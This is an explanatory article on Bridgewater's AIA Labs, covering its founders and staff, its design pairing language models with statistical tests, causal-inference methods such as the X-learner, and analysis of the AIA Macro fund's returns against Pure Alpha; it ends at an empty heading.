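# Bridgewater's AIA Labs: its research, its investment fund and the departure of Jasjeet Sekhon

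## Bridgewater and the founding of AIA Labs

AIA Labs is the artificial intelligence research and investment unit of Bridgewater Associates, an American hedge fund firm. Greg Jensen, one of the firm's chief investment officers, and the statistician Jasjeet Sekhon founded it in 2023. They wanted to build what the firm calls an artificial investor, a computer system that would match or beat expert humans at everything investors do. The lab runs a fund with clients' money, builds research tools for Bridgewater's own investors and publishes studies of forecasting and of how AI models learn. Sekhon left in March 2026 for Google DeepMind, Google's AI unit. Most public information about the lab comes from Bridgewater itself or from unnamed sources in news reports.

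### The firm and its funds

A hedge fund is a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. Its managers can borrow and sell short (bet that a price will fall) more freely than those of an ordinary mutual fund. A macro fund is a hedge fund that bets on whole economies by trading assets such as government bonds, currencies, commodities and stock indexes. For example, a manager who thinks British inflation will last longer than other traders expect might sell British government bonds short. In 2015 Business Insider's *Ray Dalio is building robots* quoted Dalio, Bridgewater's founder, as saying he could be "short or long anything in the world".

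Dalio started the firm in 1975 in a two-bedroom apartment in New York. By mid-2026 it was based in Westport, Connecticut, and managed about $102 billion, according to the Reuters report *Bridgewater’s flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility* (Sen, 2026). Its clients are mainly large institutions. The flagship fund, Pure Alpha, trades on judgments about whole economies. Sen lists several other funds, including All Weather, two funds for Asia and China, and the lab's AIA Macro fund. Dalio gave up control in 2022 and sold the last of his stake in 2025. Nir Bar Dea is now chief executive.

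Pure Alpha is named after alpha, the return that comes from skill rather than from the general movement of markets. If shares as a whole rise 10% in a year and a fund with the same market risk rises 13%, its alpha is about three percentage points. Alpha is scarce because every bet that beats the market needs someone on the losing side. A year or two of alpha can also easily be luck.

### Rules written by people

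For most of its history, Bridgewater has looked for alpha with an expert system, software that applies rules written by human experts. Jensen described how the system developed in a podcast interview that the firm published as *Co-CIO Greg Jensen on AI, Our Outlook, and Optimistic Pricing* (2023). Around the time he arrived in 1996, the firm already had trading rules, but people carried them out by hand, using egg timers. Computers gradually took over storing the rules and applying them without lapses, and people came to focus on ideas.

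An idea for the system began with an investor's view about why some price moves. Colleagues drew out the reasons by questioning the investor, which Jensen says is surprisingly hard because people often cannot explain their own judgments. They then wrote the reasoning down as an algorithm, collected or constructed the data it needed, and tested it against as much history as they could. If the algorithm held up in testing, the computer applied it from then on.

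The same interview contains an example of this cause-and-effect reasoning. When interest rates rise and share prices fall, households usually save more. Companies then sell less and lay people off, worried households save still more, and a recession follows. Jensen expected this to happen after the Federal Reserve's steep rate rises of 2022, but by mid-2023 it had not. Government payments during the pandemic had left households with so much cash that they kept spending. Jensen admitted the mistake and said there were reasons he should have seen it. The reasoning was sound for the cases its makers had in mind but left out a cause that had rarely mattered before, which is a weakness of any system of written rules.

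Jensen says many competitors tried the alternative of letting a computer find patterns in past prices by itself, and failed. One reason he gives is that there is too little data. An economic cycle takes about seven years and a debt cycle can take 70, so even a century of records contains only one or two complete debt cycles. The other is that markets change as the people in them learn, which makes older records a poorer guide. More frequent measurements do not help much, and Jensen compared them to a record of every heartbeat in a person's life, which is an enormous amount of data but of no use when a heart attack comes.

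In *AIA Labs*, an introduction to the lab's work, Bridgewater says it believes its system "is the world's most valuable expert system". Outsiders cannot test that belief. The firm's size is some evidence that its method made money for a long time, but its later returns are weaker. In a Bloomberg article, *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*, Basak (2024) reported that Pure Alpha had had more than a decade of mostly lackluster returns, including a 7.6% loss in 2023.

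### Ferrucci and the first AI team

Jensen says his interest in machine learning at the firm began in 2012. At the end of that year, Bridgewater hired David Ferrucci from IBM, where he had led the team behind Watson, the computer that beat human champions on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* Ferrucci had spent nearly 20 years at IBM Research, according to the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering (CASE), which elected him a member in 2020.

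As Jensen tells it, Watson was a strange credential for the job because it had won by applying statistics to a mass of text and "had no idea why it was doing what it was doing". Ferrucci wanted to build what Watson lacked, a reasoning engine, meaning software that works through why a conclusion should hold. That suited Bridgewater, whose whole method was to write down causes. In March 2015 The Global Treasurer's *Bridgewater Associates to focus on machine learning* (2015) reported that a new AI unit of six people would start under Ferrucci the following month.

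Ferrucci later founded Elemental Cognition, with Bridgewater as a partner, to put a reasoning engine on top of statistical AI. Bridgewater says he was at the firm from 2012 to 2021. Meanwhile, the firm had begun to make modest use of machine learning to monitor the cost of executing its trades. Short-term trading data is plentiful, so the shortage of data that troubled Jensen in other areas mattered less there.

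Jensen also invested his own money in AI companies. He says he joined OpenAI's first funding round when it turned from a charity into a company, and Basak reports that he was later one of Anthropic's first investors. Both companies later supplied models for the lab's work, so Jensen has had a personal financial interest in the technology he promotes at Bridgewater.

### Sekhon's arrival

Sekhon came to Bridgewater from academia. He took his first degree at the University of British Columbia and his doctorate at Cornell, then held professorships at Harvard, the University of California, Berkeley, and Yale, where he was the Eugene Meyer Professor and his post covered data science and political science. He researches causal inference, which tries to work out from data what causes what, particularly when the data are scarce and noisy, as Jensen complains they are in markets.

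Bridgewater's pages give different years for Sekhon's arrival. *Greg Jensen and Jasjeet Sekhon Recognized as Top AI Experts*, which Bridgewater published in December 2023, gives 2016. The firm's biography of him, *Jasjeet Sekhon*, has him joining in 2018 as Head of Machine Learning, and Basak and Sen also give 2018. The later date is almost certainly right. He continued his academic career after joining, and Bridgewater still described him as a Yale professor at the end of 2023.

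### The launch in 2023

Basak reports that Bridgewater formed a division called Artificial Investment Associate Labs, or AIA, early in 2023, five years after Sekhon arrived. An investment associate is a junior analyst at Bridgewater, so the name means a machine version of that role.

Two things had changed by then, and one was how much profit the firm kept. Jensen says it kept little while Dalio was the main owner. After the handover, it began to retain earnings on a large scale and could pay for projects that would lose money at first.

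The other was the language model, an AI system trained on text that reads and writes language. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had made such systems famous. A language model is trained on a vast amount of writing to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. It picks up a great deal about the world this way, but it learns to produce plausible text, which may be false. People in the field call such errors hallucinations. Jensen said in June 2023 that the model behind ChatGPT and the Claude model of the day performed at about the level of a first-year employee on the tests Bridgewater gives its investment associates. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did significantly better than the average first-year, he said. But he called using a language model to pick stocks "hopeless". He was interested in the technology because a passable junior analyst in software could be copied millions of times,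 provided that something else caught its mistakes.

He also said that the models would not do the job as released. One remedy is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. For instance, a general model can train on thousands of documents that experts have sorted, until it sorts new ones as they would. In 2023 the lab was wary of fine-tuning models on Bridgewater's own views. Jensen reasoned that a model trained on the firm's thinking would soon produce ideas very similar to Bridgewater's, and he wanted ideas that the firm did not already have. The lab did, however, use the firm's data from the beginning.

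That reserve seems to have faded. In its introduction, the lab now lists a private collection of written reasoning about markets, the feedback of experienced investors and the firm's economic database among the things it inherited. The database is "bitemporal", meaning that it stores both the period each figure describes and the day the figure became known. Economic statistics are revised for months or years, and the two dates let a researcher test an idea on what investors knew at the time.

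### The people

Bridgewater's *Oliver Simon Recognized as a 2026 Institutional Investor Hedge Fund Rising Star* says that Jensen selected six people to launch the lab, including Simon. Simon had earlier worked with Jensen on strategies for trading the shares of individual companies, which the firm had not tried at scale for years. By June 2023 the lab had 17 members. Jensen led it while keeping his other duties at the firm, and the other 16 worked only for the lab. In November 2023, Bridgewater's *Nina Lozinski Named to Forbes' 30 Under 30* put the team at more than 20.

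Lozinski was 27 when Jensen asked her to help start the lab. She had joined Bridgewater in 2017 with a degree in computational and applied mathematics from the University of Chicago, and had run Jensen's research team for two years. According to Bridgewater's *Nina Lozinski*, she also hired and trained more than 50 new analysts a year. At the lab she shares responsibility for investment research decisions.

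Aaron Linsky, the lab's first chief technology officer, built the computing platform it uses for research. He joined Bridgewater in 2008 as a data analyst and has since moved to run engineering for the Alpha Engine, the part of the firm responsible for Pure Alpha, according to Bridgewater's *Aaron Linsky*. Sekhon was chief scientist but had no investing responsibilities at Bridgewater, Sen reports, so others, chiefly Jensen, made the investment decisions.

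The lab has since grown to more than 50 scientists, engineers and investors, some of them from leading AI companies, according to Bridgewater's *Aspen Institute Selects Nina Lozinski for Its 2026 Technology Leaders Initiative*. Bridgewater's early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Product Engineer, AIA Labs*, offered between $1 million and $1.5 million a year, including bonus and long-term incentives.

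### Who founded it

Accounts differ on Sekhon's role in the founding. When he left for DeepMind, he wrote that he had co-founded the lab with Jensen in 2023, as quoted in CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*. A biography Bridgewater published in June 2026 also says he co-founded it with Jensen. The firm's earlier biography does not mention a founding, and the lab's introduction describes the work as "spearheaded" by Jensen alone. Sen writes that Sekhon played a "key role" in building a lab that Jensen leads, and that the firm made its bet on its AI strategy in 2018, under Jensen.

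AIA Labs grew out of a longer effort that Jensen began in 2012 and Sekhon joined in 2018. The lab, as a unit with its own staff, dates from 2023. An *Institutional Investor* article from January 2026, which Bridgewater summarizes on its site, gives 2022 as the year of its creation, but Basak and the firm's pages about Lozinski and Simon all give 2023 and are better evidence. Sekhon calls himself a co-founder, as does Bridgewater, and nobody has disputed the title. Jensen had more authority, since he ran the venture and chose the people who launched it.

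### The goal

AIA Labs aims to build an artificial investor that can "meet or exceed expert human performance" in everything investors do, according to the lab's introduction. The same page later describes the goal more bluntly as a fully artificial investor that can outcompete humans. The engineering advertisement describes the planned system as a "general-purpose intelligence" that can carry out systematic investment research.

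Bridgewater's public language was milder in the first year. Its November 2023 page on Lozinski described a reasoning engine that could "assist in the development of new research insights". On its 2026 pages, the firm says the lab's mandate from the outset was to build an investor that beats people. The two descriptions are not entirely incompatible, since Jensen was already talking in June 2023 about software that would do the work of Bridgewater's analysts at far greater scale. But at the start the firm did not advertise a replacement for people, rather than an assistant to them, as openly as it did later.

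Jensen told Basak that the work needed its own unit because people with day-to-day responsibility for Pure Alpha would have treated it as a "side hobby" and would never have had the focus for so large a jump. The jump was to a strategy in which people train a machine and the machine determines the rules. In Bridgewater's other strategies, the *Institutional Investor* article explains, AI helps people turn their intuitions into rules more efficiently.

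## How the lab's systems are meant to make investment decisions

In Jensen's design for the artificial investor, language models propose theories about markets, statistical models test the theories on past data, and language models then put the results into words. Language models can suggest explanations for almost anything but are bad at telling which ones are true, while statistical models are precise about the past but, in Jensen's words, "terrible about the future". The fullest public account of the design is still the podcast interview that Bridgewater published in June 2023, a year before the AIA Macro fund opened, so the present system may differ.

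### From a theory to a test

The statistical models draw on Bridgewater's own economic database. Jensen says its data go back much further than the data other investors use. The language models contribute general knowledge from their training.

Basak reports two questions that the lab used in testing. One was how asset prices would respond if Donald Trump won the 2024 election and raised tariffs on Chinese goods. The other was how the Federal Reserve's quantitative tightening, in which the central bank shrinks its bond holdings, would affect bond prices.

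The second question can illustrate the loop, with invented details. A language model might propose that bond prices fall because private investors have to absorb more government debt, and that they fall further when the government is borrowing heavily. A statistical model would estimate from past cases whether prices moved that way and by how much. It might find an exception, such as countries whose banks had plenty of spare cash. A language model would then describe the exception in ordinary language, suggest a reason for it and propose another test.

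Jensen does not think the theories are especially creative, but he values how many there are. In 2023 he said that language models "pretty much understand the concept of greed" because they have read everything written about it, whereas a statistical model has only columns of figures. A year later, Basak quoted him as saying that large language models "don't know what greed is". That quotation may be missing context, because the design depends on language models supplying some knowledge of human motives.

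Linsky described the engineering in a filmed conversation with Amazon Web Services, which supplies much of the lab's infrastructure. According to the company, the system is supposed to analyze data, generate hypotheses and improve itself over time. An automatic summary of the film, Video Highlight's *Generative AI Journeys*, gives more detail but may contain errors. It describes "blueprints", sequences of steps for answering a complex question. Each step calls a language model or other software, and its output feeds the next step. Dividing the work this way makes sense because language models handle focused tasks well but struggle with complex analysis.

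The lab does more than ask a model to predict prices. At a 2025 investors' conference at Stanford, covered in *AI beyond the black box*, Lozinski said that predicting market returns directly "is still too hard". She added that AI will answer any question but most of the answers will be bad, so much of her work is finding the good ones.

### "De-optimized, explicable tabular learning"

Bridgewater's summary of Basak's 2024 article describes the firm's own statistical technology as a "de-optimized, explicable tabular learning process". Bridgewater does not define the phrase, and it does not appear in Fortune's reprint of the article.

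In tabular learning, the familiar part, an algorithm uses a table of data to try to find a formula that predicts one column from the others. A table of market data might have a row for each month and columns for inflation, interest rates and the change in share prices. "Explicable" presumably means that a person can find out why the formula gives its answer.

"De-optimized" probably means that the lab deliberately doesn't choose the formula that best fits the past, because the best fit is often an accident. Suppose researchers try 1,024 worthless rules for predicting whether shares will rise or fall in each of ten years. If each rule has an even chance of being right in any year, its chance of being right in all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. On average, one worthless rule will have a perfect record, and a program that selects only for the best fit will pick it. Statisticians call this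 overfitting. A de-optimized process might instead choose a rule with a weaker record but a good reason to expect it to work.

Jensen hinted at another meaning in 2023, when he spoke of finding "appropriate, unoptimized data" for a given theory. On that reading, researchers choose data because it suits the question, before they know whether it supports the theory. The lab may well follow both practices.

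A lab that uses language models to produce theories in bulk needs some such protection, because the more theories it tests, the more will pass by luck. In a talk recorded in the notes *Jasjeet Sekhon, Yale*, Sekhon warned about p-hacking, the practice of searching through many results for one that looks statistically significant. He said that people use such results to promote their ideas, and that those who rely on them can be fooled. Bridgewater has not published how many theories the lab tests for each one it trades on.

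### Where people come in

Jensen told Basak that people help with risk management, data acquisition and trade execution. Lozinski shares responsibility for research decisions, and Amazon Web Services mentions human oversight. It is unclear from these accounts whether a person approves each trade or only sets limits in advance and steps in when something looks wrong. The difference matters because, if experienced investors can reject any trade they dislike, the fund's results partly measure their judgment.

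The legal notice attached to Bridgewater's introduction to the lab allows for either arrangement. It says the firm may use AI tools "directly for investment and asset allocation decisions" once it has determined that the use and oversight are consistent with its obligations. It also warns that the tools' outputs will inevitably contain some error.

Clients have often asked Jensen how he would stop the machine from getting out of control. Part of that problem is still unsolved. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that Linsky told a conference in October 2026 that nobody had yet worked out how to keep autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) from exposing the firm to security or operational risks.

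Outsiders know roughly how the lab investigates a theory, but Bridgewater has not disclosed which statistical models the fund uses, how it turns a theory that passes its tests into a position of a certain size, how often the system trades or how often people overrule it.

### Why the lab distrusts patterns

The lab's case for this elaborate process starts from the shortage of market data that Jensen complained of. Its other main argument concerns exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the cases does not matter. Formally, observations X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same under every reordering π:

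P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_π(1), …, Xₙ = x_π(n))

Bridgewater argues that markets differ from subjects such as photographs of cats because new technologies, crises and policies keep changing how markets work. With photographs, a researcher can shuffle them, train a program on some and test it on the rest, and the test will give a fair idea of how the program will do on new ones.

In September 2011, for example, the Swiss National Bank promised to keep the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, and it bought euros whenever it had to. A program trained on the next three years of prices would have learned that the euro reliably stopped falling as it approached 1.20. In January 2015 the bank abandoned the policy, and the euro fell below one franc the same day. The days before and after the announcement were not exchangeable, and no amount of data from before it would have revealed the danger.

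An investor who asked why the pattern held would at least have known what it depended on. But even people who understood the bank's policy could not tell from that when it would end, and many of them lost money when it did.

Even a very large dataset can mislead. Jensen's example was Zillow, an American property website that used an algorithm to buy houses it judged to be underpriced. Zillow had prices for houses everywhere, but only over a fairly short period, so the data contained little about how a housing cycle moves all prices together. It also bid against people who knew things about particular houses that its data lacked, so when Zillow won an auction, it was often because the other bidders had spotted a problem. The historical prices did not reflect this because they came from a market in which Zillow was not yet bidding.

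Alex Smith, a senior portfolio strategist at Bridgewater, told the Stanford conference that causal understanding matters even more now, because so many events result from government policy and have few precedents. The lab's statistical models are meant to catch the language models' mistakes by using past cases, so this check is weakest when there are few precedents. The lab then has to rely more on whether a theory sounds sensible.

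### The X-learner

Sekhon's field is causal inference. According to the notes on his talk, it needs more than ordinary machine learning because a model can predict an outcome without showing which way causation runs, and because nobody ever observes what would have happened to the same case under a different decision.

The X-learner, which Künzel, Sekhon, Bickel and Yu published in 2019, estimates how the effect of an action differs from case to case. For example, Sekhon described in his talk an experiment in which people received messages about whether their neighbors had voted. The messages raised turnout by about eight percentage points on average, and by more among occasional voters. The X-learner is particularly useful when the group that received the action is much smaller than the group that didn't, or the reverse.

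Suppose a researcher wants to know how a surprise rise in interest rates affects a currency over the next month, and whether the effect depends on the government's debt. Only three of the 300 past cases include a surprise rise.

| Government debt | Average change in currency without a rise (99 cases each) | Change with a rise (one case each) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +2% | +3% |
| Medium | 0% | +1% |
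| High | −2% | −1% |

In these made-up figures, a rise adds one percentage point at every level of debt. A simpler method, the T-learner, can get this wrong. It trains one model on the cases without a rise and another on the cases with one, then subtracts the first prediction from the second. The three cases with a rise are too few to support a detailed model, so the cautious choice is a model that predicts their average, +1%, for every country. Subtraction then gives an effect of −1 point for low debt, +1 for medium debt and +3 for high debt. These differences between debt levels are false and arise because one model is detailed and the other is crude.

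The X-learner starts with the same two models and then takes four more steps:

1. For each case with a rise, it uses the detailed model to estimate what would have happened without one, and subtracts that from the actual result. This gives 3 − 2, 0 subtracted from 1, and −1 − (−2), which all equal +1.
2. For each case without a rise, it uses the crude model to estimate what would have happened with one, and subtracts the actual result. The averages are −1, +1 and +3.
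3. It trains a new model on each set of estimated effects. Call the model from the first set τ₁ and the model from the second τ₀.
4. It combines them with the formula τ(x) = g(x)τ₀(x) + (1 − g(x))τ₁(x), where x is the level of debt and g(x) is the probability of a rise at that level.

Here g is 0.01 at every level of debt. The formula gives 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 1 = 0.98 for low debt, 1 for medium debt and 1.02 for high debt. It puts most of the weight on the estimates that rely on the detailed model, so it almost recovers the true effect.

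The X-learner makes good use of scarce data, but it still needs a fair comparison between cases where central banks raised rates and cases where they didn't. If an unrecorded reason for a rate rise also moves the currency, the estimated effect of the rate rise will wrongly include that movement. The method also doesn't make past and future data exchangeable, so if a new policy changes how interest rates affect currencies, the old estimate will be wrong.

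No public source shows that the AIA Macro fund uses the X-learner. Bridgewater's biography of Sekhon says that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Netflix have included his methods in their machine learning platforms, but it does not say that the fund uses them.

### Markets as a test of AI

The lab also sees markets as a test for AI in general. Researchers usually compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A model can do well on a benchmark because the answers were in its training text, or because it found a way to score points without the skill the test is meant to measure. Bridgewater argues that markets "cannot be hacked or memorized", and that they will remain a useful test however good AI systems become.

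Jensen's favorite example of the weakness of other tests comes from the board game Go. One of the strongest programs could beat any professional, until a mediocre player with a computer science background used another program to search for a flaw in its play. The flaw was that it didn't block a very large encircling move that a child would have blocked. Human players never allowed this move, so it was missing from the games the program had learned from. Markets are a demanding test because they are full of people looking for such flaws.

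The claim about memorization is true only of future prices. The text used to train a language model in 2025 records that share prices crashed in March 2020 and then recovered. If a researcher asks the model to invest as though it were February 2020, it may do very well without any skill. This is foreknowledge bias, and it affects the lab's own loop. A model trained on accounts of past events can propose a theory that fits them, and the statistical test will then seem to confirm it. Bridgewater's database can keep later revisions of economic figures out of a test, but it cannot remove what a language model learned in training.

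Lozinski acknowledged at Stanford that it is hard to tell whether a system is reasoning or remembering. The lab's best answer is that it trades with real money, because a system cannot have memorized future prices. But live trading is a slow test. Investors often measure skill with the Sharpe ratio, which is a fund's average yearly return above cash divided by the usual size of its yearly swings. The strength of the statistical evidence that the return is not luck is roughly the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A fund with a respectable ratio of 0.5 would need 16 years for this figure to reach 2, a common threshold for significance (0.5 × √16 = 2).

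Investment returns are also open to a kind of hacking. Suppose a strategy sells insurance against crashes, earning 1% in a normal month and losing 30% in a month with a crash, and each month has a 4% chance of a crash. The strategy loses about 0.24% a month on average, but it has about a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) of going two years without a crash, in which case its record will look perfect. A system that learns only from recent profits could easily settle on such a strategy, so someone has to examine its risks as well as its returns.

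### Whether explanations make the system better

Bridgewater insisted on explanations before it set up the lab. *Approaches to Data and Machine learning* reproduces a passage in which Dalio worries about people who act on the cause-and-effect relationships in machine-learned algorithms "without understanding them deeply". The lab also argues that explanations improve the system itself. It mainly draws an analogy with mathematics, where language models solve hard problems more reliably when they write out the steps. It adds that written reasoning helps its systems learn and its staff find errors.

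The analogy is only partly convincing. Writing out the steps probably helps with a long economic argument. But a mathematical answer is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it immediately. A trade can make money for reasons unrelated to the argument behind it, so a profit is weak evidence that the reasoning was good.

A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer. Suppose researchers test a model on data from early February 2022, and it recommends buying oil, citing low inventories. The explanation is plausible, but the model may have recommended oil because its training text described Russia's invasion of Ukraine later that month. Anyone who relied on the explanation would think the model understood the oil market. The risk is greater when a language model explains what a separate statistical model has done, since it can describe the calculation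 fluently but wrongly.

Jensen replies that people are no better at explaining themselves, as Bridgewater learned from questioning its own investors. In the Bridgewater interview he said that the lab questions its models in a similar way, by adding or removing information and seeing how the answer changes. In the oil example, if a researcher deleted the figures on oil stocks and the model still recommended buying, the stated reason could not have been essential. If the model still recommended buying after the researcher had removed every relevant figure, it would probably be relying on memory.

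This is a much better test than reading the explanation, and it works on statistical models too. Jensen said in 2023 that the technique was still being researched and that a model's explanation of itself would never be perfect. Bridgewater has not published how often such tests catch a false explanation, or whether a model has to pass them before the fund trades on its conclusions.

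## The AIA Macro fund and its returns

The AIA Macro fund invests clients' money based on decisions made by the lab's system. It returned 13.2% a year from its launch in late 2023 to September 29, 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026), which cites figures that unnamed people gave Reuters. Pure Alpha earned much more over nearly the same period. Less than three years of results is too little to tell whether the system has skill or has been lucky.

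Bridgewater formally calls the strategy the Bridgewater AIA Labs Macro Strategy. The firm states in *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools* that AI tools generate its "investment logic".

### From a test to a fund

Basak reports that Bridgewater began testing the strategy late in 2023 with about $100 million from Pure Alpha. Bridgewater opened the separate fund on July 1, 2024, with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients. Some accounts therefore date the launch to late 2023 and others to July 2024.

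Official records fit the second date. In the Department of Labor's *Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2025), Bridgewater gives June 28, 2024 as the start date of one of the funds through which clients invest. DTCC's *New Sponsored Member* (2024), a notice from the company that clears most American securities trades, lists another AIA entity as joining its government bond service on July 5.

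The published returns include the test period, so about seven months of the record come from trading a small amount of money before any client had chosen to invest in the fund. This probably makes the record look better than it should, since Bridgewater might never have opened the fund if the test had gone badly. A record starting on July 1, 2024 would be fairer, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate it.

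### Clients and size

American investment firms describe their private funds to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a public document called Form ADV. *Bridgewater Associates, LP*, a data service's summary of the version from August 2026, lists two AIA entities, both organized in the Cayman Islands:

| Entity | Gross assets | Owners | Share owned by non-US investors |
|---|---|---|---|
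| Bridgewater AIA Labs Macro Trading Company, LP | $3.28 billion | 14 | 64% |
| Bridgewater AIA Labs Macro Trading Company II, LP | $3.68 billion | 22 | 72% |

The first is a master fund with a minimum investment of $10 million, according to hedgefundslist's *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP*. A master fund does the trading for several smaller funds that clients join, so one "owner" may represent several clients. The clients' names are not public. Some clients are probably American workplace pension plans, since the Labor Department form is for funds that hold such plans' money.

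The two entities' gross assets total $6.96 billion, but Sen put the fund at about $4.5 billion in mid-2026. The figures probably differ because gross assets include whatever a fund has bought with borrowed money, without subtracting the debt. Bridgewater as a whole reported $150.2 billion by the SEC's measure but only $102.4 billion of client assets. If the same ratio held for the AIA entities, clients' share would be 6.96 × 102.4 ÷ 150.2, or about $4.7 billion, which is close to Sen's figure.

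The combined gross assets of these two entities have roughly tripled from the $1.17 billion and $1.02 billion listed for 2025 or earlier in *Bridgewater Associates LP*, a profile on the data site aum13f. Bridgewater has also added an American version of the fund, based in Delaware. Bridgewater (2026) reported in an April 2026 SEC notice that this version made its first sale in August 2025 and had taken $100.05 million from two investors.

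The higher press figures for the fund's size are harder to reconcile. At the end of 2025, Sen (2025) called it a $5 billion fund, and two days later Kumar (2026), in *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025*, wrote that it had "raised more than $5 billion". If it had held $5 billion on January 1, its 8.1% return over the next six months would have brought it to $5.4 billion by the end of June, without deposits or withdrawals, instead of $4.5 billion. Clients may have withdrawn about $900 million, or the $5 billion may have included money they had promised but not yet paid in. Either way, the fund is only about 4% of what Bridgewater manages.

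### The published returns

The table compares the fund with Pure Alpha and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The S&P 500 figures exclude dividends.

| Period | AIA Macro | Pure Alpha | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | not published | 11.3% | about 23% |
| 2025 | 11% to 11.9% | 33% to 34% | 17.0% (to December 29) |
| First half of 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 16.4% (to September 29) | 18.4% | – |

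Pure Alpha's 2024 return comes from *Institutional Investor*, and the figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Sen, Kumar and Hedgeweek. The AIA fund's 11.9% return for 2025 runs to December 29, while the 11% given by Kumar and the January 2026 *Institutional Investor* article on Bridgewater covers the full year. The fund may have lost a little in the last two trading days, or the sources may be describing versions of the fund with different terms.

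The 11% return is after fees, as Bridgewater says on its own page about the *Institutional Investor* article that the returns in it are "net total". The other figures come from unnamed people, and the news reports do not mention fees. Those figures are probably also after fees, because hedge funds usually quote returns that way.

The difference between returns before and after fees can be large. Many hedge funds have traditionally charged 2% of a client's money each year plus 20% of the profit. On those terms, a fund would have to earn nearly 16% to leave its clients 11%. Bridgewater doesn't publish its rates. Its Form ADV brochure says they are negotiable and that clients may pay a percentage of assets, a share of profits or both. The funds can also bear some of the cost of research, data and technology, which could be considerable for a strategy that runs on AI. The Labor Department form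 shows that one AIA fund paid Bridgewater $1,377,386 in its first six months, but the rate can't be calculated without knowing the fund's size.

### Working out the first 13 months

Nobody has published the fund's return from its launch to the end of 2024, but the annualized figure implies one. An annualized return is the steady yearly rate that would have produced the same total. Suppose trading began on December 1, 2023. By September 29, 2026, the fund had been running for 2.83 years, and 13.2% a year for that long multiplies money by

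1.132^2.83 = 1.42

In other words, $100 became about $142. The growth in 2025 and in 2026 accounts for part of this:

1.119 × 1.164 = 1.30

The rest must have come earlier. Dividing 1.42 by 1.30 gives 1.09, a return of about 9% over the first 13 months.

Sen reported an annualized return of 11.3% in mid-2026, when the fund was 2.58 years old. The same calculation with these figures, 1.113^2.58 ÷ (1.119 × 1.081), also gives about 9%, so the press figures are at least consistent with one another. The result depends somewhat on the starting date, which is not public. It would be about 11% if trading began on October 1, 2023, and 8% if it began at the end of that year. Using 11% for 2025 instead of 11.9% raises the original estimate to about 10%.

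The fund's initial 9% return was modest, given that Treasury bills, the short-term government debt that investors treat as nearly risk-free, returned a little over 5% in 2024. A fund that trades mainly through derivatives can keep much of its money in bills or similar assets and earn that interest regardless of how its trades perform. On the estimate above, the lab's decisions added only about three percentage points in 13 months.

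The fund did better later. Treasury bills returned a little over 4% in 2025, so the fund beat them by about seven percentage points that year, and by more in the first nine months of 2026.

### Pure Alpha and the problem of risk

Pure Alpha's returns of 11.3%, 34% and 18.4% compound to a gain of about 77% between the end of 2023 and September 2026, or 23% a year. The AIA fund gained 42% over a slightly longer period.

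But the two funds take different amounts of risk. A manager who borrows to double every position doubles both the fund's gains and its losses, so a higher return may reflect larger positions rather than better investment choices. Investors usually measure risk by volatility, the standard deviation of a fund's yearly returns. If a fund's returns follow a bell curve and its volatility is 15%, it will finish within 15 percentage points of its average return in about two years out of three.

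The *Institutional Investor* article calls the two funds "AIA Labs 15" and "Pure Alpha 18 Percent". The numbers are probably each fund's target volatility. Bridgewater's other funds have similar labels, including one in the Form ADV whose name ends in "@15%". If so, Pure Alpha takes about a fifth more risk than AIA Labs, and a fair comparison would scale down its profits above the bill rate in proportion.

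In 2025 Pure Alpha returned about 30 percentage points more than Treasury bills. Scaled to the AIA fund's level of risk, that excess is 30 × 15 ÷ 18 = 25 points, and adding back the 4% from bills gives a return of 29%. The AIA fund earned 11%, so the difference in risk explains little of the gap between the two funds' returns.

If Treasury bills paid about 3%, the same adjustment cuts Pure Alpha's return for the first nine months of 2026 from 18.4% to roughly 16%, about level with the AIA fund's 16.4%. Both adjustments assume that the funds' actual swings matched their targets, but Bridgewater has not disclosed the size of those swings.

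Pure Alpha is also hard to beat just now, because 2025 was an exceptional year for it. Kumar notes that it made less than 3% a year between 2012 and 2024. Sen partly attributes the recovery to a decision by Nir Bar Dea, Bridgewater's chief executive, to restrict new money and return some to clients, since a smaller fund can trade more freely.

Comparing the fund with shares is even less useful. Investors can track the S&P 500 for almost nothing, so they pay a macro fund to make money from other sources, including in years when shares do badly. The index rose more than 55% from the end of 2023 to mid-2026, while the AIA fund gained about 32% from its launch to the same date. The S&P 500 has not fallen in any calendar year since the fund launched.

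### Whether it moves with Pure Alpha

A client who already owns Pure Alpha might want the AIA fund even at a lower return if the two make and lose money at different times. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the funds always move together in proportion, and at 0, one fund's results don't help predict the other's.

Suppose a client puts half its money in each, with volatilities of 18% and 15%. The volatility of the combination is

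√(0.25 × (18² + 15² + 2 × ρ × 18 × 15))

where ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 1, the answer is 16.5%, the plain average, and the client has gained no protection. If ρ is 0, it falls to 11.7%. The expected return is the same in both cases, so at zero correlation the client gets it with almost a third less risk.

Bridgewater has not published the correlation between the AIA fund's returns and Pure Alpha's, and the press has reported too few returns to estimate it. Both funds made money in every period for which figures exist. Their returns were identical in the first half of 2026, and in the third quarter the AIA fund made about 7.7% and Pure Alpha about 9.5%. In 2025, though, their returns differed so much that the funds must have held different positions or sized them very differently.

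Some overlap between the two funds seems likely, because Jensen oversees both and the lab started with Bridgewater's economic data and its investors' written reasoning. A machine that learned from those could easily reach many of the same conclusions as the investors. Comparing the funds' monthly returns, which clients presumably have, would show fairly well how much they overlap.

### Other macro funds and other machines

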